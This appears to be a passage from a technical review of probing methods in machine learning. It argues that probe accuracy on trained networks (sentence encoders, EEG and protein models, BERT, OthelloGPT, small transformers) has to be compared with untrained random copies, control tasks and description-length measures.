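Several labels that sound grammatical are close to sums over the words of a sentence, which makes them mostly degree one under the degree rule. In 95.2% of Conneau and colleagues' test sentences for tense, the main verb had the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. A probe on the average of the word vectors reached 87.8% on this task, so it is unsurprising that a probe on an untrained LSTM reached 88.7%.

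The protein labels in Lu and colleagues' tests seem to be similar. Besides untrained networks, they tested a *one-hot* encoding, which has a separate entry for each possible amino acid at each position. A linear regression on these entries adds up one effect per mutation and cannot represent interactions between mutations. It still predicted the brightness of variants of a fluorescent protein better than all three pretrained networks they examined. When a sum of separate effects predicts labels this well, the labels can't show much about what pretraining added. On six other sets of mutations, the untrained networks came close to their pretrained counterparts. This does not hold for every protein task. *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (2025) found that pretrained vectors were better than random vectors of the same length at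 predicting how fast variants of an enzyme work. That comparison used a random forest, a nonlinear model built from decision trees, and assigned one random vector to each type of amino acid.

Labels that depend on word order are harder. Conneau and colleagues devised tasks in which a probe must detect that two adjacent words or two clauses have changed places, or that a noun or verb has been replaced by another that fits the neighbouring words about equally well. Both research groups ran these tasks:

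| Task (accuracy in %) | Pooled word vectors | Untrained LSTM, Wieting and Kiela | Best trained encoder, Wieting and Kiela | Untrained LSTM, Conneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word is present | 87.5 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 62.7 | 76.2 | 82.1 | 68.8 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 32.0 | 35.6 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 55.2 | 69.4 | 70.3 |
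| Clauses swapped | 53.8 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Word replaced | 50.5 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 73.0 |

In Wieting and Kiela's results, the untrained LSTM matches the trained encoders at identifying words and falls furthest behind at detecting whether adjacent words have been swapped, where guessing gives 50%. A dimension count suggests why. Judging whether two adjacent words are in a natural order requires combining them, and there are 300 × 300 = 90,000 products of an entry of one word vector with an entry of the next. If these products were orthogonal, 4,096 features could capture at most 4.6% of each on average. Real word vectors have more structure, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why a random encoder might do poorly on word order and still have ample dimensions to represent individual words.

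Conneau and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. Their untrained LSTM detected swapped neighbouring words about as well as the best trained encoder in the other study, and it scored 73% at detecting replaced words, while averaged word vectors scored at chance. They could not explain the second result, since the replaced word may be anywhere in the sentence, and concluded that the architecture must have some other useful bias. The network also labelled 83% of the sentences in a sample as modified, when only about half were.

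A flaw in the pooling is a more likely cause. To process sentences in batches, software pads the shorter ones with zeros. If it includes the padding when taking the maximum, negative values become zero, and a sentence's vector depends on which other sentences are in its batch. Wieting and Kiela found that InferSent's published scores had this problem. On four sentiment and opinion datasets, 70% to 92% of the affected sentences belonged to one class, so the zeros partly revealed the label. Reshuffling the batches noticeably lowered accuracy on some of these tasks. They did not try this on the replaced-word task, but Conneau and colleagues' scores suggest the same flaw there. With logistic regression, all their LSTMs that used the last state scored between 50% and 53%, whatever their training, while those that took the maximum scored between 59% and 73%. In Wieting and Kiela's study, which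 corrected the padding, the untrained LSTM scored at chance.

### EEG models and their random twins

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Since about 2024, several groups have released EEG *foundation models*, networks pretrained on large collections of recordings for use on many tasks. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) paired each of six such models with a "random twin", an untrained copy of the same architecture. They fitted a logistic regression to the averaged activations at each of several depths, chose the best depth on validation data and scored that depth once on test data. They also fitted the same classifier to *band power*, the strength of the signal at each electrode in five frequency ranges.

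The scores below are for classifying five stages of sleep and four imagined movements, where guessing would give 0.20 and 0.25.

| Model | Sleep, pretrained | Sleep, untrained | Movement, pretrained | Movement, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.354 | 0.301 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.278 | 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.316 | 0.344 |
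| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | not tested | not tested |
| Jeon and colleagues' own model | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| Band power | 0.511–0.520 | | 0.514–0.516 | |

Including two further tasks, emotion recognition and detecting the brain's response to a target stimulus, the untrained twin did at least as well as the pretrained model in 9 of 23 comparisons. On three other datasets, the scores of two random draws of the same untrained network differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in one case, so one twin gives only a rough baseline. Of the 23 differences between the twin and the pretrained model, 14 are larger than that 0.030 average, and 10 of those favour pretraining.

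High scores for untrained networks make sense if the label depends on the signal's power at certain frequencies. A random filter lets some frequencies through, a nonlinearity such as squaring makes the output positive, and averaging over time then gives the power at those frequencies, which is only a degree-two function of the signal. On emotion and imagined movement, however, direct measurements of band power beat every model, trained or not. Averaging the activations may have discarded the signal's location on the scalp, which helps distinguish imagined movements. But when Jeon and colleagues replaced the average with a trainable pooling layer, both models they tested on three related datasets scored lower.

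Unlike Zhang and Bowman, Jeon and colleagues found no general advantage for pretraining when labels were scarce. They cut the training set to 10% for six models on three datasets. The pretrained score minus the untrained score rose by more than 0.02 in only five of the 18 cases, and it was still negative in three of those five. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the difference will grow only if pretraining has made the label easy to learn from a few examples. There is little sign that it had in most of these cases.

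Two studies from November 2026 found much larger benefits from pretraining. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, frozen pretrained encoders scored an average of 0.176 higher than random ones on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. *EEGDash Corpus* reports that linear probes averaged 0.331 and 0.333 over seven tasks on two trained versions of an encoder, and 0.200 on an untrained one.

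Jeon and colleagues scored the twin at its best layer, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. On the three datasets where they report the effect of layer choice, it changed scores by at most 0.023 for the twins of the five public models. Differences in models, tasks and inputs are more plausible explanations. For example, they gave CBraMod 5-second recordings although it was pretrained on 30-second ones, a mismatch that could hold back a pretrained network but not an untrained one. Together, the three studies show that the untrained baseline has to be measured for each model and task, but they don't support a general claim that EEG pretraining does or doesn't help frozen probes.

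### Differences between architectures

The theory is weakest at predicting which untrained architecture will do well. The kernel at initialization depends on the architecture, so scores should differ, but none of these studies used an encoder's kernel to predict its score. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, the untrained convolutional encoder did worse than the average of its own input vectors on six of the ten tasks. That would fit the finding that many random layers make all inputs look alike, but sentence length was easier to predict from this encoder than from any other untrained one. In Lu and colleagues' study, an untrained protein network with convolutional filters and 512 outputs beat a plain random network with 1,024. They speculated that the filters pick up local patterns in the sequence.

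Amid and colleagues found that architectures with better random features also tended to be more accurate after training, when trained without artificially varied copies of the images. Small convolutional networks did better than very deep ones on both measures. In ResNet-18, the weight initializations and activation functions that gave the best random features were already known to work well in trained networks. Amid and colleagues proposed that training starts from the representation at initialization and improves it. But removing ResNet-18's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, made its random features worse and left its accuracy after training about the same. A theory of fixed features can explain why the random features got worse, but it doesn't predict how much the network will gain from training.

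It also doesn't explain why pretraining sometimes makes a label harder to decode. EEGPT's probe for imagined movements scored 0.278, barely above chance, while the probe on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.379 and varied by only about 0.003 between seeds. Training may have discarded information about movement, or left it in directions too weak for a penalised probe to use. The mismatch between the pretraining and test recordings may also be responsible. Jeon and colleagues' comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities.

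## Probe claims about transformers, tested against untrained copies

The EEG comparison used only one untrained copy of each model, although two random draws of the same network could differ by as much as 0.115. With more copies, a researcher can test whether a trained network's advantage is larger than the differences among random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of test and applies it to three standard probing tasks. Other recent studies ran untrained copies of transformers on hidden states, a board game and word categories. The theory suggests checking each label's degree in advance, as well as how much the label depends on the last few tokens (words or pieces of words), which random layers preserve fairly well.

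### A p-value from random copies

The test has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the trained network's activations and record its held-out score.
2. Draw B copies of the network with new random weights. Train the same kind of probe on each copy, with the same labelled examples, and record its score.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

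If training made no difference to the probe's score, the trained network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the scores of the B untrained copies. It would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099.

The three experiments used 20 copies each, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. For significance at the 5% level, the trained network had to beat every copy, because one match would raise p to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, the result would still be significant if up to four matched it.

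Testing many layers makes a false positive more likely. The paper's title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which Bennett and colleagues showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Probing the 12 layers of BERT has a milder version of this problem. If a researcher divides the 5% level by 12, each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.0042, which requires at least 239 untrained copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy needs fewer copies, because it is a single test.

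### Sentiment and parts of speech

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. A linear probe predicted whether a review was positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the sentence. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 20 random copies. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers.

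The untrained copies beat guessing because the label has low degree. Much of a review's sentiment is a sum over its words, and an average of random word vectors still carries information about which words occurred. But this doesn't explain why training failed to help. A trained network places "awful" near "terrible", which should help most when labels are scarce, just as training helped most with scarce labels for Zhang and Bowman's grammatical tags.

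The small number of examples may have hidden a real difference. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe had 900 training sentences for 768 features. By Cover's count, a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of that many points, so a weakly penalised probe would overfit on both kinds of network. Requiring BERT to beat all 20 untrained copies also made a modest advantage hard to detect. The result is weak evidence that BERT's training did nothing for sentiment, but it shows that the probe's above-chance accuracy was no evidence that training had helped.

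In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of tagged news text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier studies of BERT. Only those layers scored significantly above the random copies, and their advantage over the copies was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

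Both checks fit this outcome. The label depends mostly on the current token. In Zhang and Bowman's data, guessing each word's most frequent tag was right about 90% of the time. Skip connections carry the current token's vector through the random layers, so a probe can learn the usual tags of common words. Only the remaining cases require the network to combine a word with its context.

### Random everywhere, or only in the blocks

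A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*, and then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks of attention and feed-forward layers. In the copies of BERT, both the embeddings and the blocks were random. The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomized its blocks but kept its trained embeddings. Ridge regression then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on their names.

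The embeddings alone predicted the coordinates far better than guessing. Passing them through the random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones in the early layers, and by the final layers their score was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies' average. A gap of that many standard deviations can still be a small gain in R² if the random copies' scores vary little.

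The fall to 0.38 is consistent with deep random networks tending to give all inputs similar representations. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, 2026) found that random transformers push their representations of different sequences strongly towards a common direction. The differences that remain are harder for a penalised probe to read.

Randomizing the whole network tests whether training created the structure anywhere in it, while randomizing only the blocks tests whether the trained blocks add to what the embeddings already supply. For place names, the two baselines would probably score very differently. Random embeddings of "Lyon" and "Marseille" are no more alike than those of "Lyon" and "Osaka", so a fully random copy could place a new town only through word pieces that its name shares with others. Compared with that copy, even the R² of 0.38 would correctly count as learned, because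 the embeddings came from training. But it would not be evidence that the blocks had built a map of the world. For that, the trained blocks have to beat random blocks that receive the same embeddings.

A fully random copy can also show that a probe is detecting something other than what the researcher intended. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained probes to tell text a language model had memorized from text it had not. On the study's measure of separation, averaged over layers, the small model Pythia-70M scored 0.323 and a random copy scored 0.188. The random copy had memorized nothing, so its probe must have used other differences between the texts, such as their vocabulary.

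The average does not show that the results differed greatly by layer. The random copy scored highest at the first layer (0.327) and fell to −0.042 by the sixth, while the pretrained model reached 0.643 at the fourth layer and scored 0.241 at the sixth. Training therefore seems to have contributed most in the deeper layers, although this comparison used only seven sequences.

### Belief states

Several researchers have used probes to look for belief states (the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to a sequence's hidden causes) in transformers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested such probes against untrained copies of the transformers. The transformers were small, with two layers and 64 activations per position, and were trained on sequences from a process with four hidden states. At each step, the process emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend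 on its current state, and then either moves to a new state or stays in the same one.

In the "easy" version, the four states emit the first symbol with probabilities of 0.78, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.10. If all states are equally likely before an observer sees this symbol, the probability of the first state rises to 0.78/0.94, or 0.83. The process may then change state, which lowers the first state's probability to 0.61 for the next step. In the medium and hard versions, the states' emission probabilities overlap more, so each symbol gives less information about the state.

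All the trained networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as the ideal observer, with an average loss within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the observer's. Ridge regression predicted the observer's beliefs from the activations of a trained network, the activations of an untrained copy, or the last four symbols. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted beliefs and the observer's, which is zero for a perfect match.

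| Version | R², trained | KL, trained | KL, untrained | KL, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The trained network had no reliable advantage over its untrained copy in predicting the beliefs, and four symbols predicted them at least as well as either network. The R² of 0.925 is therefore not strong evidence that the network has learned to track beliefs.

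Both checks would have predicted this. The hidden state's influence on later states shrinks by about a third per step, leaving roughly 17% after four steps, so older symbols add little. The degree is also low, especially in the hard version. When each symbol shifts the belief only slightly, the shifts are nearly additive, so the belief is close to a weighted sum of recent symbols, which a linear probe can compute from the symbols themselves.

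Abdullah X also tested whether the activations form distinct groups that correspond to hidden states. He sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state, and counted how often one cluster followed another. He then measured the KL divergence between these frequencies and the true transition probabilities.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Trained, cluster labels shuffled |
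|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one (p = 0.32), presumably because the latest symbol is usually enough to identify the state. In the medium version, the trained network did better for all five random seeds (p = 0.009). A single symbol is less informative there, so a good grouping has to combine several, and nothing has trained the untrained network to group its activations by such combinations. In the hard version, neither network did better than shuffled labels.

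Researchers often conflate the claim that a network's output depends on how its activations cluster with the claim that training improved those clusters. In the easy version, the output clearly depended on the activations, although training had hardly improved the clusters. Replacing a trained network's activation with one from a different cluster changed its output by a KL divergence of 0.236 on average, compared with 0.009 for a replacement from the same cluster.

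These networks are very small, and the process is simple. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a variable with eight hidden states in more realistic text, where each state affects many different words. A linear probe on the best layer of a model trained on this text reached an R² of 0.49, while one of the study's control models scored low.

A label that depends on distant tokens doesn't always favour the trained network, either. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether probes could locate a change injected into a language model's activations. For a pretrained model, accuracy was 53% right after the list that contained the injection. At a distance of 256 tokens, it was 14.8%, which was lower than the scores for random networks and close to the 14.1% measured with no injection. Training can reduce a network's record of earlier inputs,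 as Zhang and Bowman found for neighbouring words. Even the 14.1% was significantly higher than the accuracy with shuffled training labels, for reasons the study could not establish. A comparison with chance alone would therefore have been misleading.

### The Othello board

The state of an Othello board combines a very simple label with a complicated one. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. They trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates.

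| Probe | Random copy, range over layers | Trained network, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7% |

The probes on the random copy did much better than always guessing "empty", which gives an error of 47%. This is expected from the label's degree. A square is empty if its token has not yet occurred, which depends on a sum over past moves. Untrained attention roughly averages the past tokens, so a probe can recover that sum even for moves made long ago. A probe that recognised every empty square (53% of the total) and guessed the colour of the others at random would have an error of 23.5%, slightly lower than any probe on the random copy achieved.

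Colour has a higher degree. The players normally alternate, so a network has to combine the square with the move number to determine who placed a disc. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 such combinations and only 512 activations. If the combinations were orthogonal, the dimension count would limit the activations to capturing at most about 14% of each on average. They are not quite orthogonal, because players fill each square only once, so the figure is only a rough guide to the difficulty. Flips also make colour depend on many later moves. The theory therefore predicts the large gap between the random copy and the trained network on the nonlinear probe.

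*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) separates the effect of flips from the rest by using a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. It measures how much of the possible improvement over this baseline a probe achieves:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The reported figures imply that the no-flip board is right about 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white did worse, reaching 74.5% on the trained network, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. A nonlinear probe reached 89.2%, which is 45% of the possible improvement over the no-flip board. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reached 98.6%, or 92% of the possible improvement.

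*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) had introduced these relative labels. The labels help because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. This is the XOR pattern again, so a linear probe can't compute colour when the network represents the two facts separately. The poor result with black and white came from the choice of label, and a researcher who ran only that probe would have concluded that training had added very little.

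Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is hard to interpret. Their table lists accuracies of 34–37% for a random GPT, but always guessing the most likely state of each square at each move gives 61.8%, and Li and colleagues' probes reached 71–73% on a random copy. A properly fitted probe should not do so much worse than a fixed guess. If the figures were error rates, the accuracies would be a plausible 63–66%. Either way, the trained network's 99.6% is far above all of these baselines.

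In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) objected that probes can exploit spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations were highly similar, which they considered stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the models had learned to represent the board.

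Alignment also needs an untrained baseline. Two very wide random networks of the same architecture have nearly the same kernel, so the inner product between the activations for any two inputs is nearly the same in both networks. Some rotation will then align the two sets of activations almost perfectly, although neither network has learned anything.

### Reading one dimension at a time

The probes so far combine many activations, which is how random features become useful. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked at single dimensions of language models instead, and used only the sign of each activation. They fed tokens to a model one at a time and defined 175 concepts, such as animals or currencies, by lists of about 50 tokens. A dimension's score for a concept is

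½ (1 + |p₊ − p₋|),

where p₊ is the share of the concept's tokens that make the activation positive, and p₋ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The score is 0.5 if the sign is unrelated to the concept and 1 if it separates the concept perfectly. They counted a concept as found if its best dimension scored at least 0.75.

As a control, they repeated the search on one randomly initialized copy of each of three models:

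| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Concepts found, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

In their main analysis, the trained versions of these models gave 175 of 175 concepts, 175 of 175, and 168 of 171.

Chance would explain most of the random copies' scores. If each sign were an independent coin toss, p₊ would have a standard deviation of 0.07 for 50 tokens. Among 2,560 dimensions, the largest deviation from one half would typically be about 0.26, which gives a best score of 0.63. The Qwen and Gemma copies scored slightly below that. The Mistral copy scored above it, which Nalagatla and colleagues attribute to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. When they searched that copy without predefined concepts, they found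 only one group of tokens, and its members (including "widely", "itched" and "installed") had nothing obvious in common.

With a single random copy per model, the significance test described above could never give a p-value below 0.5. The difference is still convincing because it appears in three models and across many concepts. But a random copy that fails this test may still have usable information in its activations, because a linear probe could combine dimensions that are individually uninformative. In 2025, Heap and colleagues used a different method, sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, and obtained interpretable-looking features from random transformers.

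Another control, randomly rotating the activations, would test whether the concepts line up with individual dimensions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such rotations as one of several baselines that take little compute. A rotation is useless as a baseline for a ridge probe, because the probe's weights can rotate in the same way, leaving its score unchanged. But it does scramble the signs of individual dimensions. If the sign-based scores stayed high after a rotation, the concepts would not depend on the particular dimensions that training had produced.

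A prediction based only on degree and recency would have been wrong here. Each concept depends only on the current token and is a sum of one term per token in the vocabulary. But a random network gives every token an unrelated vector, so no single dimension is likely to have the same sign for most animals. A probe on such vectors has to learn each token separately, as with Zhang and Bowman's tags. To predict an untrained copy's score, a researcher should therefore also check how many of the test tokens appear in the probe's training examples.

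## What a successful probe is evidence for

The usual argument from a probe's score to a claim about training has two premises:

1. The probe scores high on held-out data.
2. Such a score would be unlikely if training had not built a representation of the label.

A successful probe is evidence that training built a representation of a label only if the label can be decoded from the trained network and could not have been decoded before training. A held-out test can establish the first condition. The second can fail because a wide random layer makes many labels decodable without any training. It fails for the sentiment of film reviews, where BERT's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of its untrained copies, but holds for the parity of five particular coin tosses out of 30, which random layers of ordinary width barely represent.

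### The evidence as a ratio

By Bayes' rule, a researcher who sees a high score should multiply the prior odds that training built a representation by the *likelihood ratio*:

P(high score, if training built a representation) / P(high score, if it did not).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe scores high 80% of the time when training has built a representation and 60% of the time when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so a high score should raise a researcher's confidence that training built the representation from 50% to 57%. If the second figure is 2% instead of 60%, the ratio is 40 and the researcher's confidence should rise to 98%. The trained network's score is the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from that score alone which case applies.

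When probes often succeed on untrained networks, a failure can be more informative than a success. With the first pair of numbers, a low score has a probability of 20% if training built a representation and 40% if it didn't. A low score therefore halves the odds that training built one, which lowers the researcher's probability from 50% to 33%.

Sorting scores into high and low also throws information away. Suppose untrained copies score 0.80 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, and networks that have learned the label score 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Almost every network of either kind scores above 0.75, so knowing only that a score is above 0.75 gives almost no evidence of whether the network has learned the label. But if the scores are normally distributed, a score of exactly 0.88 favours learning by more than 1,000 to 1.

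Untrained copies are only a stand-in for the denominator of the ratio, which covers every way a network could score high without representing the label. Training may have built a representation of something else. For example, a probe for whether statements are true might succeed because the network represents how common such statements are in its training text. A probe on an untrained copy would fail on this label, so the comparison would wrongly favour the conclusion that the network represents truth.

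Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, probed for benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. A probe that separates possibly leaked questions from fresh ones may be using differences in topic or style, so Braun subtracted a baseline for such differences. But the baseline was itself a noisy estimate, with a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used for the test. Including this uncertainty raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The same can happen to anyone who subtracts the score of one or two untrained copies of a network and treats it as exact.

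### Why the amount of information can't settle it

A more general objection is that probes can't measure how much information a network holds about a label, because researchers already know the answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument with *mutual information*,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

the number of bits by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T. Let S be the input sentence.

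1. The activations are a function of the sentence. By the data processing inequality, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function maps the activations back to the sentence, and the same inequality gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The assumption that different sentences produce different vectors was plausible, because there are uncountably many possible vectors but only countably many sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved it for transformer language models, both at initialization and during training, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). They also found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six models, and gave an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*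 (2026) notes that the proof covers GPT-2 and that the only difficulty is computing the input text.

The activations of an untrained transformer, taken at all positions together, hold the same amount of information about tense or sentiment as those of a trained one, and so does the raw text. Averaging the activations over the sentence can lose some of this information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

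Their experiments show where the argument stops applying to real probes. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less. BERT's activations can't actually contain less of this information, because they determine which word is present and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had too few examples to learn that mapping. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12% of the label's entropy.

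A probe can at most measure how easily it can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and left ease of extraction for others to define. Pimentel and Cotterell defined it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) by replacing the true probabilities with the beliefs a probe forms from N examples. Their measure is how much the activations reduce cross-entropy on new examples, compared with a predictor that ignores them. The data processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so a network can add usable information by rearranging the information already there.

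The measure can also be negative. With few examples, BERT and two similar models made predictions of grammatical relations worse, because the probes overfitted. On parts of speech, probes learned much more slowly from random word vectors than from fastText, but in English the two learning curves nearly met with enough examples. The learning-curve formula predicts this behaviour for a kernel with small eigenvalues on the label.

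### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can also learn a label that has nothing to do with what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags. A word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs, so "run" might always count as an adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

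They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers on top of its word vectors:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right. Cover's count makes this less surprising, because a hyperplane can fit random labels for about two examples per feature, and a couple of thousand common words make up most of any text.

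A control task keeps the network and randomizes the labels, so it tests how much of the score the probe could have produced by memorising. An untrained copy keeps the labels and randomizes the network, so it tests how much of the score the encoder's training produced. Neither can replace the other, as Hewitt and Liang's own results show. They also probed an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors:

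| Activations | Accuracy, parts of speech | Selectivity, parts of speech | Accuracy, grammatical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 20.6 | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 84.5% |

These figures are for linear probes on parts of speech and for bilinear probes, the equivalent for pairs of words, on grammatical links. The untrained LSTM's selectivity of 20.6 is far above the 4.5 of the large probe on trained ELMo, so high selectivity is not evidence that an encoder learned anything in training. The three encoders differ only slightly in accuracy on parts of speech, but much more on grammatical links, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on.

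Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the accuracy on random tags, which was 75.7% for the untrained LSTM and 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. So word identity is harder to read from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang make the reasonable but indirect inference that a probe on that layer must use something other than word identity to reach the same accuracy on real tags.

Selectivity depends on the encoder as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached the same conclusion from a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, and questioned the assumption that only the probe itself can learn such labels. In random-feature terms, a random tag is a degree-one function of word identity, a sum with one term per word, so any encoder that preserves word identity makes it decodable. Pimentel and colleagues add that selectivity penalises memorising, although knowing a word's usual tag is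 part of knowing a language.

Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC (a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore doesn't explain those scores, but this control doesn't test whether probes on an untrained network would score as well.

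### Description length

Accuracy at the end of probe training says nothing about how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort in bits. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If there are K classes, sending N labels without a probe takes N log₂ K bits. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of p cuts the cost of that label to −log₂ p bits. But Bob needs the same probe, so in the *online code* they train it along the way:

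1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

The description length is the length of the whole message. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take one bit each. If a probe on a trained network then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If a probe on an untrained copy gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 until it has seen 500 labels, and 0.9 after that, the total is 471. The message for the untrained copy is about twice as long, even though the two probes end up equally good.

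Description length distinguishes real tags from random ones where accuracy does not. On ELMo's word vectors, below the LSTM layers, a large probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which depend only on the word. The random tags still took more bits to encode, 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags.

Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random orthonormal matrices. For each label, the table gives a probe's accuracy and the online description length in kilobits:

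| Label | Word vectors alone | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Role in an event (such as agent) | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

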